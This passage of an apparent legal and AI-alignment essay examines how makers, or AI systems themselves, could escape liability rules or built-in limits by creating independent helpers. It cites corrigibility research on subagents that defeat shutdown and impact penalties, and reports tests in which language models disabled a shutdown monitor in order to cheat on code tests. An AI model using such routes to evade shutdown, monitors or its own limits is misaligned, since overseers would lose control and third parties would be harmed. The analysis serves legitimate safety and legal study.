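A similar problem could arise without any company trying to avoid damages. Developers often limit what an AI system may do, but if the limits cover only the system's own acts, a system that could achieve more without them might build a helper that lacks them. The courier company's collection system, for instance, might have a rule against making false statements about customers, and the helper it builds might not. In both cases the rule depends on whose act it was, and the maker can arrange for the act to be someone else's. But a judge can later refuse to accept a suspicious arrangement, whereas a limit inside an AI system works as written until somebody changes it.

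### An illustration with numbers

In this invented example, a loyal helper earns its maker 100 and has a 0.1 chance of doing 600 of harm. Because the helper means to serve the maker, the maker pays for any harm. The expected cost is 60, which leaves the maker with an expected 40.

An independent helper earns only 70, because it isn't trying to make money for the maker. It is also twice as likely to do the same harm, but the maker doesn't have to pay for that harm, so the maker keeps the whole 70.

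| Helper and rule | Earnings | Expected harm | Maker's expected payment | Maker's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Independent; maker owes nothing | 70 | 120 | 0 | 70 |
| Independent; maker owes everything | 70 | 120 | 120 | −50 |
| Independent; direct claims succeed one time in four | 70 | 120 | 30 | 40 |
| Independent; maker gives up assignment and control | 30 | 120 | 0 | 30 |

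If we count the victims' losses too, the loyal helper produces a net gain of 40 and the independent one a net loss of 50. But under the purpose test, the maker prefers the independent helper, because choosing it means giving up 30 in earnings to avoid 60 in liability. If the maker had to pay for all the harm either helper caused, it would build the loyal one.

The victims could still sue the maker for its own carelessness. If such claims succeed more than one time in four, the independent helper's advantage disappears. That assumes the damages equal the harm and ignores legal costs. If juries doubled the award with punitive damages, the threshold would fall to one in eight.

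However easy one in four is to reach, the victim first has to find out who made the helper. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that people risk liability merely by creating or using AI systems, so they will prefer systems that are hard to trace to them. People already hide behind layers of subsidiaries, and starting another copy of an AI model is far easier than setting up a company. If the man on the register cannot discover that the courier company built the helper, he cannot hold the company liable for its carelessness.

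The result also depends on how a court reads § 7.07. If an act falls outside the scope of employment merely because the helper did not intend to serve the maker, the maker can assign and supervise the work and still owe nothing. Read literally, the section makes the maker liable for all assigned or controlled work, whatever the helper's purpose. To escape liability, the maker must also stop assigning and controlling the work, so the courier company could no longer tell the helper to concentrate on large debts or to leave a valued customer alone. If this cuts the helper's earnings to 30, the company does better with the loyal helper.

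Employers already make a similar trade when they use independent contractors. They do not control the contractors' work and are usually not liable for their torts. But the victim can sue a contractor, who may have insurance, while nobody can sue the register helper.

The literal reading can also have the bad side effect of rewarding makers for removing an off switch. An opportunity to control an employee may be enough for liability, so a company that keeps an off switch has arguably kept control. If the helper would still earn more than 40 without the switch, the maker does best by removing it. Fewer makers would find independence worthwhile under this reading, but those who did would leave systems running that they could not stop.

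### What the victim could answer

The man on the register can reply that although the helper may not have meant to serve the courier company, the company chose the helper's goal to make money. If the company expected false listings and wanted them because they would frighten customers into paying, it intended the harm and is liable for it. If it didn't expect them but should have, it was careless.

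This reply fails if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Suppose the company tested the helper thoroughly, and the false listing came from an odd mismatch between two court databases that no sensible tester would have found. The company built the helper on purpose, but building it was not a tort. Victims most need vicarious liability in cases like this. Pointing to the company's own choice gives the man only a direct liability claim, which he had anyway.

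A court could go further and hold, in line with Huberman's assumption about machines' goals, that a machine's purpose is whatever its maker built it for. The register helper would then always serve the courier company. This rule would deal with deliberate schemes, but it would abandon the Restatement's test, and it works less well for goals that nobody chose. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI agent's objectives as emerging from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, in a process that no human fully controls or observes. A company may therefore end up with an independent helper by accident. Under the purpose test, the company would then have less reason to correct the helper's goals, because a correction could make it liable.

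The man could also argue that "any purpose of the employer" is very easy to satisfy. A helper might collect debts only so that the company will keep paying for the helper's computing power. It would still be serving the company as a means to something else, like a driver who works only for his wages. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents need resources to achieve almost any goal and cannot run without computing power. A helper that depends on its maker for these resources will often have some reason to keep the maker in business.

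That would defeat many attempts to exploit the purpose test, but a company with good lawyers would choose a goal like the register helper's. The helper does not act to bring in money. The payments are a by-product of its work, and if the company has paid for its computing power in advance, its goal gives it no reason to keep the company in business.

### When an AI system makes the helper

Now suppose that the company's collection system, rather than the company, built the register helper while trying to collect unpaid charges. The law on subagents deals with a similar chain of people. The Third Restatement defines a subagent in § 3.15 as a person whom an agent appoints to do what the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The subagent is an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

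If a court applied § 3.15 by analogy, the company could not treat the helper as a stranger merely because the collection system had built it. But the man would still have to show that the helper counted as an employee and acted within the scope of employment, so the purpose test would apply again, this time to the helper. The appointing agent's responsibility under § 3.15 is owed to the principal, so it does not directly help an outsider.

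An independent helper may not be a subagent. Under § 3.15, a subagent must be an agent of both the appointing agent and the principal, but the register helper doesn't act on anyone's behalf or under anyone's control. An agent also needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent, and the company could argue that it never authorized the system to build anything.

The man may do better to rely on the collection system's own act. The system built the register helper to get the company's debts paid, so building it meets the purpose test. If building it was careless by the standard a court would apply to a human debt collector, the company would be liable, whatever the helper's own purpose was.

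This seems to be the man's best argument because it relies on the maker's purpose, which the company cannot easily disown, rather than the helper's. It still fails if the helper looked safe when the collection system built it. Courts would also need a way to find carelessness in a system that has no legal duties. And if the system had stopped serving the company before it built the helper, the man would face the same problem with the system's purpose that he faced with the helper's.

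### Disloyal helpers and the A-corp

An employer usually wants loyal employees for reasons unrelated to liability, and the same should be true of AI helpers. Arbel and colleagues develop this point in their proposal for an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key that lets it act for the A-corp. The manager could issue more limited permissions to other AI systems. One might be allowed to inspect a network's settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.

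Under this proposal, any act that an AI system takes with the A-corp's credentials is the A-corp's act, so the A-corp cannot argue that a subagent exceeded its authority. Arbel and colleagues contrast this with ordinary companies under § 228(2).

They expect managers to be careful about whom they trust. In one of their examples, a copy of Anthropic's Claude model holds the A-corp's key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy, with instructions to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for a share of control. If the first copy gives it full control, the second may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight. The first copy can instead give it a harmless task, such as looking up cars to the airport, and trust it with more later. An A-corp whose managers too often misjudge whom to trust will run out of money and computing power, so the surviving A-corps should mostly be those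 with coherent goals.

This is a good reason to expect most helpers to be loyal, but it doesn't defeat the argument about the purpose test. The numerical example already includes a cost of disloyalty, since the independent helper earns 30 less. That cost would have to exceed the 60 of liability the maker avoids before the maker would prefer a loyal helper. Arbel and colleagues also think a manager could profitably use even badly misaligned systems by giving them narrow permissions and letting them spend a little of the A-corp's resources on their own projects. The register helper doesn't need access to the courier company's bank account, so it has little opportunity to betray the company.

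Disloyalty also harms an A-corp partly because the A-corp is liable for what the disloyal system does. Under the purpose test, disloyalty would often end the maker's liability. So the paper's argument shows why makers would avoid independent helpers under the A-corp rule, but not why they would do so under the purpose test.

The A-corp would remove the reward for choosing a helper with the wrong motive, but it leaves two other ways to avoid paying. One is limited liability, which the authors favor for owners. If the independent helper runs in an A-corp with only 100 to lose, the owner's expected loss is 20 instead of 120. The owner then nets 50, more than the 40 from a loyal helper for whose harm the owner is fully liable. The owner would net 90 from a loyal helper in the same A-corp, so there is no longer a gain from making the helper disloyal. But a victim who loses 600 collects at most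 100. Courts can sometimes hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital, and the authors would accept more liability for owners if experience showed a need for it.

The other gap is that a manager could release a helper with no credentials, because an AI system that acts without them has not, in law, acted for the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues answer that such a helper would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. They admit that this pressure does not protect strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, and they would eventually make registration compulsory for AI systems that deal with the public. The man on the register is also a stranger, since he never chose to deal with the helper and had no chance to check its credentials.

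I would also question one of the authors' reasons for limiting owners' liability, except that the objection is really one of arithmetic.

They say that holding an owner liable deters nothing if the owner could not practicably have prevented the harm. In the numerical example, perhaps no amount of care could reduce the independent helper's 0.2 chance of doing harm. Full liability would still lead the maker to build the loyal helper instead.

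### Limits that cover only an AI system's own acts

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, encountered a version of this problem before AI agents were common. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. One of their requirements is that the system create new agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.

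An agent that tries to maximize a score will normally resist shutdown, because it can score more by continuing to run. Researchers have examined a method called utility indifference, which adds a correction to the agent's score if somebody presses the shutdown button. The correction equals the normal score the agent expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. The agent then expects the same total either way, so it has no reason to use any resources to prevent the press.

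The problem arises when the agent builds something. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site and can choose whether the machines will stop when someone presses the button. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's normal score is 100 if it makes the machines stoppable and 101 if it skips that work. If someone presses the button, the shutdown score is 0 with stoppable machines and −1,000 with unstoppable ones.

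For stoppable machines the correction is 100 − 0 = 100, so the agent expects 100 after a press. For unstoppable machines the correction is 101 + 1,000 = 1,101, so the agent expects −1,000 + 1,101 = 101. The correction cancels the whole penalty, so the agent prefers the unstoppable machines. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however large the penalty and however small the saving.

This agent has no reason to spend resources on making its machines obey, though it is not trying to escape shutdown itself. The courier company has a stronger incentive because it gains from the helper's independence. But in both cases, the maker stays within its own limits while something it made does not.

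A later paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), gives a simple example of a partial repair. An agent that runs a car factory can build a second assembly line controlled by a subagent. One kind of subagent stops when the main agent tells it to, and the other keeps building petrol cars no matter what. One design of the main agent is indifferent between them. A modified design avoids the unstoppable subagent but gains a weak incentive to lobby.

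The parallel with § 7.07 is closer in Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, considers a robot on a grid that earns a reward when a robot reaches a blue button. To stop it from gaining too much power, its designers penalize it whenever it becomes better able to reach a red button. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a long detour.

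But the robot can also build a second robot and send it down the short route. The designers calculate the penalty from the first robot's own ability to reach the red button. Because the first robot has stayed at home, that ability has not changed, and there is no penalty.

The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south!", the first could get the red button pressed almost at once, and the penalty would apply. A maker who wants to escape the literal reading of § 7.07 must also give up some control. If the penalty is instead for losing power, the robot does better with a helper that still obeys it. A maker that understands the rule can adjust how much control it keeps.

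The designers might try to count the second robot's abilities as the first one's. Armstrong explains that this is difficult because they would have to define a subagent in advance. For example, a second robot that has no mind and simply goes straight ahead is hard to distinguish from a boulder that the first robot has set rolling. Courts can at least draw on centuries of cases about who is an employee.

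The second robot is not completely free, though. If the only short route went over the red button, sending it that way would trigger the penalty, because the first robot could get the button pressed just by waiting. In this example, the first robot escapes a limit on what it is able to do, but a limit on what actually happens would still bind it. That suggests writing limits on results where possible, regardless of whose act produces them.

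Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove the incentive to resist correction. The agent can freely refuse updates to its goals. Its designers score each action as if the agent had refused, and add a small bonus if it accepts. The agent therefore has no reason to take extra steps to block updates, and a slight reason to accept them. To cover helpers, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any agent that is not itself corrigible, and makes the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain by doing so.

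In legal terms, this holds the maker responsible for making the helper, regardless of what the helper later does or why. It would cover the register helper even if nobody foresaw the false listing. But Hudson assumes that the designers know which actions create agents of the forbidden kind, and leaves a full definition for later work. He suggests that for now they could use a rough substitute, such as any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That substitute would not cover an agent that got the same result by writing ordinary software.

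Hudson also discusses a proposal by Thornley, under which an agent compares only possible futures in which it runs for the same length of time. The agent would then have no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown and run longer. Hudson objects that the method can reduce performance and that an agent using it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. A rule about how long an agent runs must also specify whether a helper that keeps running after its maker stops counts as part of the same agent. If the helper doesn't count, the maker can obey every shutdown command and leave its work to the helper.

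### Whether people delegate to escape blame

This assumes that makers would notice the advantage and use it. There is good experimental evidence that people do something similar. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. One member, the dictator, could choose how to divide 20 points among the group or leave the choice to a second player. A fair division gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave 9 each to the dictator and the second player and 1 each to the other two. In some sessions, one of those other two could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

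The share of dictators who delegated the choice rose from 17 percent when nobody could punish to 56 percent when punishment was possible. Dictators who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31, while the second player lost 3.96. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff for dictators, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

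The second player is much like the independent helper. He gained from the unfair division himself, so the dictator could expect him to choose it fairly often without being asked, and about 40 percent of second players did. But the losers could punish the second player, while the man on the register cannot collect anything from the helper.

In another version of the experiment, which is closer in that respect, the dictator could delegate only to a die with a 40 percent chance of producing the unfair division. Dictators who delegated and got the unfair division lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for those who chose it directly. People therefore shifted some blame to the die, even though it could not deserve any, but less than they shifted to a person. It is unclear whether jurors would see an AI helper as more like the second player or the die.

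In a third version, the dictator could not choose the unfair division but could still delegate to a player who could. This resembles an AI system whose limits forbid an act that its helper may perform. These dictators lost only 1.53 points when the second player chose the unfair division, not significantly more than in the main experiment, even though the only reason to delegate was to make that division possible. People also did not learn to blame the delegator with practice. When other students played the main game ten times, the pattern of punishment stayed the same, and delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

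In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who delegated to a machine a task in which cheating paid. They report that participants asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine what to do, either by choosing the examples it learned from or by setting it a broad goal. This was true whether participants had chosen to delegate or had to.

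That finding is directly relevant to the register helper, because the courier company would get false listings by choosing a goal, without ordering them. The participants may have wanted to feel less dishonest, so the finding does not show that they were trying to avoid legal liability.

In further experiments, people gave written instructions to language models or to other people. They did not always ask the machines for more cheating than they asked of people, but Köbis and colleagues found that the machines were far more likely than humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A human employee's conscience sometimes protects strangers from his employer, and a company that replaces him with a machine may unintentionally lose that protection.

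People did the delegating in these experiments, so the results do not show whether AI systems would delegate to escape their own limits. Hudson's tests of language models are a little more relevant. Three models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they were also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time on average. The figure fell to 1 percent when their instructions described Hudson's corrigible version of the goal. However, the prompt pointed out this way to remove an obstacle, and none of the models had to come up with the idea of building a helper.

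The agents that attacked Hugging Face did give one another assignments, but the motives that the investigators found did not include shifting blame.

A direct test could follow the design of the Zurich experiment. Researchers would give an AI system a profitable task, let it hand the task to a less efficient helper, and penalize it only for harm it did itself. They would then repeat the trial with a penalty that also covered harm by the helper. If the system used the helper much more often under the narrower penalty, the difference would be hard to explain by the helper's usefulness, since the helper would be equally inefficient in both trials.
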